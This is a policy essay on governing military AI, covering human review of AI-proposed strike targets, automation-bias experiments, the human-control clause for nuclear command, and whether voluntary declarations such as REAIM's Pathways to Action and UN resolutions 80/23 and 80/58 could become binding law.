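None of these rules would protect people in a house that software has classified as a command post. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exclude defence. The Act also excludes national security, which Verfassungsblog says is hard to separate from public security in practice. The GDPR does not cover activities outside EU law, such as national security. California's law concerns employment, and it exempts automated systems that a company reasonably needs to fulfil a federal contract to develop military products.

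From December 2027, for example, the AI Act will require two people to confirm a face recognition match before a stadium can turn a man away for being on a list of banned fans. The Act will not require any confirmation if an army uses the same software to pick him out for a missile strike.

*Recital 24* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Act excludes military AI because defence policy belongs to the member states and public international law is the more appropriate framework. However, states such as Austria and the United States disagree on whether that law already requires human control.

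Joris and colleagues argue against treating military AI as separate from civilian AI, because armies increasingly buy it from companies that also serve civilian customers. They report that Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR told the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva to build on existing AI rules instead of starting from scratch. Privacy International asked states there to stop using "defence" as a blanket justification for bypassing regulation. Joris and colleagues also cite General Assembly resolution 78/265, which calls on states to refrain from using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The resolution defines its subject as AI outside the military domain, so it supports their argument less than it seems to.

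Some civilian rules would transfer easily to military use. An army could require an officer to corroborate a proposed target with separate evidence, much as California will require of a manager. Rules that rely on the affected person to challenge a decision would be harder to transfer. A dismissed worker can read the notice, ask which data the employer used and complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, but a man in a targeted house cannot contest the strike before it kills him. A military rule therefore depends more on somebody else being able to check.

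### Five questions for a rule on delegation

The civilian laws suggest five questions to ask of any rule meant to limit delegation. These questions are an informal test that no court or government has adopted.

- Does the rule name the decision? California names discipline and dismissal.
- Does it name who must take the decision? The AI Act asks for two people with competence, training and authority before anyone acts on a face match.
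- Does it require the time and information to take it? California requires the reviewer to consult evidence, but none of the three laws sets a minimum time.
- Does it provide a consequence? Breaking Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's penalty is only $500 per violation.
- Does it allow someone else to check? Regulators and courts can examine a company's conduct under all three laws. In California, once an investigator has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system.

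Even the civilian laws would not fully meet the test, so it would be unfair to expect a two-page declaration to do better on every question. The table applies the test to the Declaration as Steene and Jenks reproduce it, REAIM's Pathways to Action, and resolution 80/58.

| Question | Political Declaration, 2023 | Pathways to Action, 2026 | UN resolution 80/58, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the decision? | No. Covers the "development, deployment, and use of military AI capabilities" | Partly. Singles out "AI-enabled decision support systems", but no particular decision | No. Convenes "informal exchanges" |
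| Names who must take it? | No. "Relevant personnel" should exercise care | Partly. Encourages "clear chains of command and control" | No |
| Requires time and information? | Information in part, through training on "capabilities and limitations"; no time | Both in part. Training before use; human involvement should reflect "training and fatigue" | No |
| Provides a consequence? | No | No. States "consider" measures such as "after-action reviews and investigations" | No |
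| Lets someone else check? | Only the state's own "relevant defense personnel" | Partly. "Maintain audit trails and documentation", with no outside reader named | No. States and others exchange views |

The Declaration's lack of a consequence is deliberate, since Steene and Jenks stress that it neither alters existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. The General Assembly resolution arranged a meeting and adds no restrictions either, though the votes of 167 states, by far the most support for any of the three texts, might suggest that it does. It recognises that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies, but armies already had those duties.

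The Pathways to Action come closest to a limit. Audit trails could at least let someone find out afterwards how an officer reached her decision, though how much they learned would depend on the test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. At a headquarters, a checklist might cover whether the software has an off-switch and whether the officers attended a course. An experiment might slip false proposals into the queue during an exercise and count how many the officers rejected. An army could pass the checklist and still do badly in the experiment, and the Pathways do not call for such an experiment.

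### Responsible for a decision, or obliged to make it

The Pathways state that "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms) bear legal and ethical responsibility". Like the similar promise in the Call to Action, this concerns who is held responsible for an act, and a person can be held responsible for something she did not decide. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay if it bites a child.

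Making a commander responsible for a weapon's strikes does not require a human to decide on each one. A commander could switch on a weapon that selects its own targets, go to sleep, and still be responsible for everything it hit. A rule that a human must decide on each strike would require him to stay awake or put someone else on duty. But that rule would not ensure accountability, since an officer could decide every strike herself and never be called to account for the bad ones.

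Many governments prefer the language of responsibility, probably because it leaves them free to organise the work as they like. It also has an advantage, because expecting to answer for a decision can change how people make it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by having students perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than the others.

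But holding an officer responsible can only make her more careful if she has time to check. Otherwise it mostly determines whom the army blames. If headquarters sends her forty proposed targets an hour, she approves forty an hour, and when one turns out to be a school, the log names her as the person who approved it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

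### Four officers and 2,400 minutes

Suppose a headquarters has four officers to review proposed targets, and each works a ten-hour shift without breaks. Together they have 2,400 minutes a day, so the time for each proposal depends on how many the software produces. The last column shows what would happen if the headquarters copied the EU's rule on face matches and had two officers review each proposal separately.

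| Proposals a day | Time per proposal, one reviewer | Time per reviewer, two separate reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 4,800 | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |

An officer with 24 minutes could look at the drone footage, find a recent photograph and telephone the analyst who chose the phone numbers. With 2.4 minutes she could perhaps do one of these, and with 30 seconds she could read the software's summary. Thirty seconds is realistic, since the officers who checked names from the Israeli system Lavender reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each.

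None of the three texts would forbid any of these workloads. A critic of the 30-second review could say that it was not "appropriate care" under the Declaration, or that it ignored the reference to fatigue in the Pathways. The army could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it had trained the officers well and considered their fatigue. Resolution 80/58 would give the critic nothing beyond existing law. The critic's strongest argument would rest on that law, which requires armies to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify how long a review must take either.

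The California law sets no minimum review time, but a 30-second review would still be hard to defend under it, because a manager could not read a personnel file or interview a witness in that time. If an investigator asked how she had corroborated the software's result, the employer would have to prove that she had.

The table shows averages, but the officers could divide their time unevenly. With 1,000 proposals, they could spend one minute on each of 900 easy cases and still have 15 minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible if somebody sorts the cases well. If the software sorts them, its mistakes are likely to end up among the cases that get one minute, because it will be confident about some of the cases it got wrong.

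A minimum review time would also slow an army less than it might seem, because the army could keep up its volume of strikes by hiring more officers. If each proposal required ten minutes of review, four officers on ten-hour shifts could handle 240 a day. Handling 1,000 would take 17 officers, and handling 4,800 would take 80. Each strike would still be delayed by ten minutes, but that would matter little against fixed targets.

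### Experiments on automation bias

More time would help only if officers used it, and experiments give some reason to doubt that they would. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid, and others had only the gauges. Students with the aid noticed about 59 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed it roughly two times in three.

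These were students, and nobody would have died if they had made a mistake. But the correct information was on the screen in front of them, whereas the officer looking at the house may have to go and find it.

The obvious remedy is to add a second person, as the EU has done for face matches. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automated aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. The AI Act may avoid some of this by requiring separate verification, since crew members work together and each can assume that the other has checked. But two officers reading the same summary from the same software could easily make the same mistake independently.

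The same experiment also tested training, the Declaration's main remedy. Training people specifically about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. This gives measure G some support for cases where the software wrongly marks a house as a command post, but less for cases where it fails to detect a family inside a real command post.

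Two later experiments are closer to the officer's work. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people chose which targets to engage. Reliable software made them faster. When fairly reliable software made a mistake, their accuracy suffered more if the software had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When the software was less reliable, both kinds of help harmed accuracy. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an army that cannot guarantee its software's recommendations are correct should let officers inspect the raw data. It also gives some support to the Pathways' invitation to industry to work on user interfaces.

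Horowitz and Kahn, who also defend the voluntary approach, ran the largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short course could give some officers just enough knowledge to trust the software too much. But the participants were members of the public, and soldiers with months of practice might behave differently.

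The evidence is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, in which participants judged whether a school should renew teachers' contracts. They did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The cockpit study made a different comparison, between people who had an aid and people who had none. Even if officers trust software no more than they would trust a human analyst, they might trust both too much.

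The studies suggest that people often fail to use contrary evidence they can see when a machine has given them an answer, and that adding a second person or a training course does not reliably fix this. Percentages measured in a cockpit simulator should not be applied to air strikes. Even so, a rule that only requires a human to approve each strike should not get much credit without evidence that the humans sometimes refuse.

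### Whether the wording has to stay open

Defenders of the texts reply that no single degree of human involvement suits every task. A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so a rule that gave an officer ten minutes to consider the decision would prevent the ship from defending itself in time. Payroll software doesn't need an officer's involvement. A fixed rule might also become outdated as the software changes. On this view, "appropriate" is the accurate word, particularly with the list of factors that the Pathways attach to it.

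Governments in the autonomous weapons talks have faced the same difficulty. SIPRI reports that "context-appropriate human control and judgment" was one of two subjects that received particular attention when they worked through their draft text in 2025. Civilian law also has open wording, as Article 14 lets oversight vary with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The reply is right that one rule cannot cover everything from payroll to missile defence, which is a good reason for the Declaration not to specify a number of minutes. But states can still write a strict rule for one kind of decision. The EU requires two reviewers for face matches in the same article that sets a flexible duty for all high-risk systems. California limited its rule to two employment decisions and did not include hiring or promotion.

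A military equivalent might apply only to planned strikes on buildings, which would leave the warship unaffected. It might require the officer to consult at least one source other than the database that produced the proposal, and to record what she found. Such a rule would also be better than a minimum time alone, because an officer who has to keep a file open for ten minutes could spend only one of them reading it.

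Undefined terms also constrain more in civilian law because someone other than the party they bind interprets them. The GDPR does not define "solely", and a lender might have argued for years about what it meant. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed the room for that argument, and lenders must follow it. The earlier American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which was dropped from the Declaration before other states endorsed it, would have been no clearer, because the army using the software would still have decided what was appropriate.

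Publishing precise rules could help an enemy, a problem civilian regulators rarely face. If an army published its minimum review time, an enemy would learn roughly how long he had to move a launcher. If it published its list of exceptions, he could try to make his forces look like targets that require slower review. This is a fair reason to keep some figures secret, but not to have none. An international text could require each army to set its own limit for a named decision and show it to a parliamentary committee or another trusted inspector. Neither the Declaration nor the Pathways contains such a provision.

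## Nuclear weapons: the clearest proposed limit on delegation

The closest military equivalent to California's rule on dismissals is the proposal that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons, since it reserves one specific decision for people. Governments should find it fairly easy to accept, because a machine that launched by mistake could destroy the state that built it. Even without a treaty, two hostile states would both have good reason to keep this kind of human review.

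This limit is therefore a good test of whether states can agree on harder ones. If they cannot write it into an international text, they are unlikely to agree on how an officer should review a strike on a house, where they would give up more speed. The test is imperfect because nuclear-armed states are unusually secretive about their nuclear forces and may resist any text that mentions them.

### The decision and the warning

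A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons relies on many other people and machines. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* describes nuclear command, control and communications as a set of connected systems for monitoring events, planning, making decisions, managing forces and carrying out orders. A rule about the launch decision alone covers only a small part of what these systems do.

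In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a malfunction and delayed reporting the alarm to his superiors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. He later told the BBC that there was "no rule about how long we were allowed to think".

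Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and others had the authority to launch. A rule requiring a human to make the launch decision would not have required a human to do his job. A government could replace him with software that sent every alarm straight to the head of state. If an alarm were false, a human would still decide whether to launch, but he would be relying on a false report and have only minutes to act.

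Even very reliable software would leave that leader in a difficult position. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, the software would report about ten false attacks and one real one, so an alarm would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of being real. A leader who knew only that the software was right on 9,999 days out of 10,000 might trust it too much. In a crisis that made an attack a hundred times more likely, the same alarm would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real, so someone has to consider the political situation as well as the alarm.

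In practice, nobody would know the software's error rate this precisely. RSIS points out that little data exists for training or testing such systems, so a program could do well in simulations and still fail in operation. An enemy might also tamper with the training data to make the system ignore certain threats.

AI could still give the leader more time to decide. If software cut the analysis of an alarm from ten minutes to two, the leader would have eight more minutes. A rule that banned AI from warning systems would lose that benefit, so a better rule would specify what a person has to check before an alarm reaches the leader.

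### The clause from 2022 to 2026

The United States, Britain and France committed in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on the use of nuclear weapons. They repeated the commitment in *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered at the UN for all three. The word "informing" matters most because it extends the commitment to warning and analysis. It would cover Petrov's work if the government concerned considered that work critical.

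In February 2023 the United States used almost the same words in its draft Declaration to say what all states should do. The text endorsed in November 2023 omits the clause. Depp attributed the omission to fears that the clause would legitimise nuclear weapons.

The Seoul Blueprint brought back a passage on human control of nuclear decisions in September 2024. At least four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China did not, though the nuclear passage may not have been the reason. The headline of GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) implies that it was, but on 16 November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", so China could accept the principle.

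Xi and Biden's wording is narrower than the three Western powers' promise because it leaves out the actions that inform a decision. China and the United States could both follow their wording while software did everything from reading satellite data to writing the leader's briefing.

As RSIS summarises it, the binding agreement that GC REAIM proposed in September 2025 is similarly narrow, covering only decisions to authorise nuclear use. The chair's foreword suggests wider "redlines on AI involvement in nuclear decision-making", but GC REAIM would need to define "involvement" before anyone could tell whether warning software crossed one.

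The Pathways to Action of February 2026 omit the subject. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. That explanation does not fit the endorsements very well, since all three nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Pathways had already endorsed the Blueprint, which includes a passage on nuclear weapons. The drafters may have wanted to avoid a subject that had divided the General Assembly two months earlier, but this is a guess.

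### Resolution 80/23

Mexico brought the subject to the General Assembly in 2025, after consultations that began in July. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it in submitting the draft, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23. In the first paragraph, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". This last phrase, repeated in the next two paragraphs, helps to address the objection that Depp reported, because a state can support human control without accepting that anyone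 should keep the weapons. Austria sponsored this resolution, although it had endorsed the US Declaration only after the nuclear clause was removed.

In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm, and put into practice, the principle that these systems will stay under human control and oversight and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States may voluntarily tell other governments how they are doing so, without prejudice to their national security. Outsiders could question a published policy, although they still could not inspect the systems.

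The draft's preamble expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows", but the draft sets no minimum time for checking an alarm. Mexico stressed that the draft created no new mechanism or process and would cost nothing, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates both of the committee's AI votes to 6 November, but the nuclear one took place on 31 October, the day France explained the three Western powers' vote. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it:

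- Against: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- Abstaining: China, India and Pakistan.

The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

### Why states that accept the principle voted no

France, Britain and the United States gave one reason, that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. They then repeated their 2022 promise. The resolution's preamble attributes that promise only to France and Britain, but the joint statement is evidence that the Trump administration still stood by it in October 2025.

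The complaint about benefits is partly fair. The preamble mentions that AI could help verify disarmament and reduce risk, but not that it could give leaders better warning or more time. Other governments shared this concern but did not vote against the text. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), also an automatic transcript, Japan says it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted for the text, although it thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

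The scope of the resolution may have mattered more. The table compares it with the two earlier commitments.

| Wording | Who accepted it | Could software send an attack warning to the leader with no person checking it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | China and the United States, 2024 | Yes, as long as a person decides on the launch |
| Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | France, Britain and the United States, 2022 and 2025 | Not if the government considers the warning critical |
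| "Human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Only under human oversight, which might not mean checking each warning |

Under their own promise, the three Western powers decide which actions are critical. The resolution covers whole systems, so it could apply to software that routes messages between bases as well as software that identifies missiles. It also asks governments to publish policies on some of their most secret equipment. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This inference is plausible, but the three governments did not give that reason.

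Russia objected to the forum because, according to RSIS, it thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before it went to the Assembly. This would give those states the first say over a danger that every country shares, though only they know how their systems work. RSIS says China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers, but it does not spell out China's reasons.

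India (2025) said that humans would make its decisions to use nuclear weapons. It abstained on the resolution because it thought that AI could improve nuclear command and control, that states did not yet share an understanding of the concepts, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan considered the resolution too narrow because AI might create nuclear dangers outside command systems. It added that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and in what they disclose.

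Mexico had softened the draft to win support. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back". The concessions may have brought in other votes, since Switzerland said the improved focus and balance had contributed to its support, though it also said the text did not take account of what is specific to human control in the nuclear field. The resolution does not define "control" or "oversight", so an officer who never questions a warning system might satisfy both by being able to switch it off.

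In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, Bjertén and Varella (2025) still considered the resolution an important step and saw grave danger in the nuclear-armed states' refusal to support it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), called it a major stepping stone because it moved the debate from who decides on a launch to how AI could cause unintended escalation earlier in the process. The Bulletin is right that this wider scope is the resolution's main advance, but it may also have lost the resolution some of the votes that mattered most.

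### Autumn 2026

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026, but an agenda item does not oblige anyone to propose a new text, and it is unclear whether Mexico or its partners did. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the First Committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons in late October, by 150 votes to 7 with 25 abstentions. That resolution is a broader disarmament text, not a successor to resolution 80/23. It refers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May, which failed to reach consensus. The conference was one of the few meetings where the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty could have made a joint commitment on AI.

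In the committee's debate that autumn, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control over military AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, in line with its general objection to UN governance of AI.

The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would be a natural place to renew the 2024 statement or extend it to warning systems, but it is unclear whether nuclear weapons are on the agenda.

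### What rivals would accept

China and the United States agreed bilaterally on a precise limit. A year later, the United States voted against a resolution on the same subject at the UN General Assembly, and China abstained. This suggests that governments more readily make such a promise to a rival than accept it as a demand from the whole Assembly. But the resolution had a wider scope, and the United States had a new president by then, so the change of forum may explain only part of the difference.

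A better test would be a narrower resolution. Mexico could propose one containing only the ten words that Xi and Biden affirmed. The United States and China would find it awkward to vote against their own statement, and India's stated position is already consistent with it. Russia might still object that the Assembly is the wrong place to discuss the subject.

Even if every nuclear-armed state voted for those words, they would settle only the first of the five questions drawn from civilian law. The wording specifies a decision that a human must make but not which human, so either a president or a submarine captain would satisfy it. It does not require that this person have enough time or information, sets no penalty for violations, and provides no way for anyone to check compliance.

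## Whether voluntary texts can become binding rules

When Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, neither country took on a legal obligation. Governments have turned some statements of this kind into binding rules and left many others voluntary. They can make them binding through a treaty, customary international law, national law, or the standards and contracts by which armies share and buy equipment.

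To compare these routes, suppose a REAIM summit recommended that an officer look at the drone footage of a house before she sees how the software has classified it.

### Four routes to law

To turn the recommendation into a treaty rule, governments would first have to give some body a mandate to negotiate. Delegates would then agree on an article and adopt the treaty, and each government would decide, usually with its parliament, whether to join. A new CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. But the CCW's current mandate, which runs to 2028, covers autonomous weapons, and no body has a mandate to negotiate on software that recommends targets.

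Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. For the recommendation to become customary law, many armies would have to show officers the footage first, and their governments would have to say they were legally obliged to. The rule would then bind even states that had never endorsed the recommendation, except perhaps a state that had objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming.

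National law is quicker, because a defence ministry could issue the rule as an order without the agreement of rival states. *Benchmark I*, a UNIDIR report by Afina and Mannsperger on a March 2025 conference, describes early steps by some governments. Singapore has a framework that says military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. The Dutch armed forces run simulations in which staff compare the decisions they make alone with those they make with AI. Neither obliges an officer to do anything before a strike, but a ministry could use the Dutch simulations to test whether seeing the footage first changes what officers decide. Even if a ministry did issue the order, a later government could easily withdraw it.

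Allies can also write common standards that each then adopts into its own rules. NATO does this for ammunition and radio equipment so that its members can fight together. Standards for AI would have to be more exact than principles, because research cited in the CIGI study suggests that even NATO allies will interpret shared principles differently. According to the study, a country that borrows another's AI system is also likely to want assurances that the system is lawful.

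A purchasing contract could put the rule into the software. The ministry would refuse to pay for a program that displayed the classification before the footage, and the company would face a legal claim if it delivered one. The contract would bind the company but not the army, which could change the setting later. A buyer can also use a contract to remove limits, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. At the UNIDIR conference, an Emirati official argued that buying technology and adding safeguards afterwards does not create accountability. His government prefers to develop systems jointly with foreign partners and build transparency into the arrangement.

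### Practice without a sense of duty

The International Court of Justice explained in 1969 that a practice becomes customary law only if states also believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The judges noted that states perform many ceremonial acts almost every time the occasion arises, but do so out of courtesy, convenience or tradition.

An army that follows the US Declaration is in much the same position, because the text creates no legal obligations. If every endorsing state trained its officers as measure G recommends, a lawyer trying to prove a customary rule would have plenty of practice to cite. But each government could answer that it trained its officers as a matter of policy, and cite the Declaration's non-binding status as evidence. If governments later began to say that the law requires such training, the lawyer's case would rest on those statements rather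 than on the Declaration.

Secrecy also weakens the evidence of practice. If an army gives its officers ten minutes per target but never tells anyone, other governments cannot accept or reject the practice as law.

Votes in the General Assembly can be evidence of what states believe the law requires. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered both the resolutions' content and how states had voted. It found that a series of resolutions calling the use of these weapons illegal did not establish that states shared that legal view, partly because many had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command would face the same objection. Resolution 80/58 had much broader support, but a vote to hold a meeting is not evidence of what a government thinks the law requires of an officer.

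A voluntary text could also become the accepted reading of an existing law. Governments could agree, for example, that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target includes looking at available footage. They do not yet agree on whether the law requires human control at all. As an example of the view that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires "meaningful human control", Bruun and colleagues cite a 2023 draft protocol from 14 delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines. They contrast it with a 2025 paper in which 11 European states, including France and Germany, hold that the human involvement needed depends on the context. Yasmin Afina told the UNIDIR conference of an argument that existing treaties and custom contain "no specific and precise obligation" concerning the human element.

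The September 2026 text on autonomous weapons affirms human control and judgment. That affirmation is better evidence of what states believe the law requires than anything in the Declaration, although the September text's legal status is still open. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, is compiling a manual on how existing law applies to AI in warfare. The manual will not bind any state, but military lawyers and judges could cite it.

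### Four earlier texts

In an October 1963 resolution, the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. That December it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled the main points between themselves, and both said they would respect the principles. The American delegate said that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it. The 2023 Declaration avoids that kind of statement. The two powers submitted draft space treaties in 1966, and the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. It repeats most of the principles and bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

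Switzerland and the Red Cross led talks on private military companies, which armies and embassies were hiring in large numbers in Iraq and Afghanistan. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, Britain and China, agreed on the Montreux Document. It restates the law that already applied to these companies and adds more than 70 good practices, but creates no new legal obligations. In 2010, 58 companies signed an international code of conduct. In 2013, governments, companies and campaigners founded an association in Geneva to certify and monitor companies and handle complaints. There is still no treaty, but Switzerland passed a law requiring security companies that work abroad from its territory to join the code, and the US State Department required membership of the association for some of its contracts.

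The UN's norms for cyberspace have changed much less. In July 2015, a group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, one of which asks states not to damage another country's critical infrastructure. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. That month, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denied involvement.

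The Singaporean chair of a later working group told the First Committee that the group had held 11 substantive sessions since 2021 and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, according to a UN transcript. In its statement to the committee, *UNGA 1C80*, the Netherlands welcomed a plan to replace the group with a permanent "Global Mechanism", but the norms are still voluntary.

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in May 2019 with the support of 42 governments. The principles cover values such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and apply to AI in general. Their definition of an AI system, which the OECD revised in 2023, is the part that became law almost word for word, in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both from 2024. Both exclude defence, so the principles had no comparable legal effect on armies.

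### What separates the cases

| | Exact wording? | Leading powers? | A way to check? | Someone to enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space, treaty in 1967 | Yes, on weapons in orbit | United States and Soviet Union | Partly. Launches were visible, but payloads were not | No |
| Montreux, code and association | Fairly, in the good practices | United States, Britain and China, but not Russia | Certification and complaints, after 2013 | Governments, as customers |
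| Cyberspace, still voluntary | Partly | United States, Russia and China | Poor. Attackers can hide who they are | No |
| OECD, civilian law | Yes in the definition, much less in the principles | United States and most large European states | Regulators, under the later laws | Regulators and courts |

All four texts had support from leading powers, so that support cannot explain why they ended so differently. It was probably necessary but not sufficient for a text to become binding. The cyber norms had the widest great-power support at the start, yet only they remain entirely voluntary.

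The Outer Space Treaty complicates the argument for enforcement, because the United States and the Soviet Union concluded it without an enforcer or a right to inspect satellites in orbit. They gave up little, since a missile could deliver a nuclear warhead faster and more accurately than a satellite could. A government hacker, by contrast, can gain from breaking the cyber norms and still deny it. An enforcer may matter less for whether states write a treaty than for whether a rule changes conduct that states want to continue. Four cases cannot prove this, but they make it risky to assume that a voluntary text will become binding if diplomats keep meeting.

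### The conditions in December 2026

REAIM offers the most precise wording for binding rules. A drafter could turn the audit trails and the named national official in its Pathways to Action into legal duties with little rewriting, but would find this much harder with the Declaration's "appropriate care". The UN resolutions on military AI in general have mostly arranged reports and meetings, and it is not yet clear what the new dialogue will produce.

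No set of talks has the support of both the United States and China. The United States has stopped work on its own Declaration, neither country joined the Pathways to Action, and only China supports the UN talks. The United States was among the 159 states that voted for the 2024 resolution but has since changed sides, which weakens HCSS's reading of that vote as an encouraging sign that the forums are converging.

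Checking compliance would be difficult even if everyone agreed to it. The CIGI study points out that a weapon can look the same with or without AI, switch between the two modes, or receive new software after an inspection. An inspector might confirm that a program showed officers the footage first, and headquarters could reverse the sequence the next day. Repeated checks or tamper-proof logs would help, but none of the three efforts provides for either. The summary that UNODA had to write for the First Committee covers what participants said in Geneva and does not examine what armies do.

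Nobody can enforce any of the texts, but the 45 endorsers of the Pathways have some power as customers. They could follow the Montreux example and agree to buy targeting software only from companies that submit to audits. This would be harder for them than it was for the clients of security companies, because only a few suppliers make the most capable AI models and the Pentagon, a far larger customer than most endorsers, wants fewer restrictions. A company could reasonably give up a Dutch contract to keep an American one.

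### What scholars of military AI norms conclude

In their CIGI study, Tim Sweijs and Sofia Romansky argue that norms spread when they are adoptable, verifiable and enforceable. A norm is adoptable if the states that matter could accept it, given their interests and values. They apply these tests to seven areas that the existing initiatives cover.

| Area | Adoptable? | Verifiable? | Enforceable? |
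|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with international law | High | Low | Low |
| Responsibility and accountability | Relatively high | Difficult | Difficult |
| Explainability and traceability | Medium | Feasible | Complicated, but standards for producers could help |
| Reducing bias and harm | Comparatively high | Potentially high | Somewhat lower |
| Reliability | Comparatively high | No overall rating | No overall rating |
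| Ability of people to take over or switch off | Relatively low | Comparatively higher | Low |
| Exchange of good practice | No overall rating | No overall rating | No overall rating |

These ratings are two analysts' judgments and are not based on measurement, but their pattern fits the diplomatic record. Governments readily promise to obey the law and remain responsible, which is hard for outsiders to check, but they are less willing to promise that people will be able to stop a system, which would be easier to check.

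In their September 2024 study, Sweijs and Romansky thought that traceability might do relatively well on all three tests, but the 2026 text on autonomous weapons leaves it out. They also thought that states would be reluctant to accept norms on human intervention, yet the same text affirms the need for human control and judgment. Governments seem to accept the general idea of control more readily than records that would show whether anyone had exercised it.

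Sweijs and Romansky are hopeful about the long run. They see the many overlapping initiatives as a source of momentum and say that laying foundations early has made later agreement easier in the past. They want negotiators to move from concepts to technical detail and to cover the whole chain from production to use. The outer space case supports their point about early foundations, but the cyber norms are less encouraging because they have not led to a treaty after a decade.

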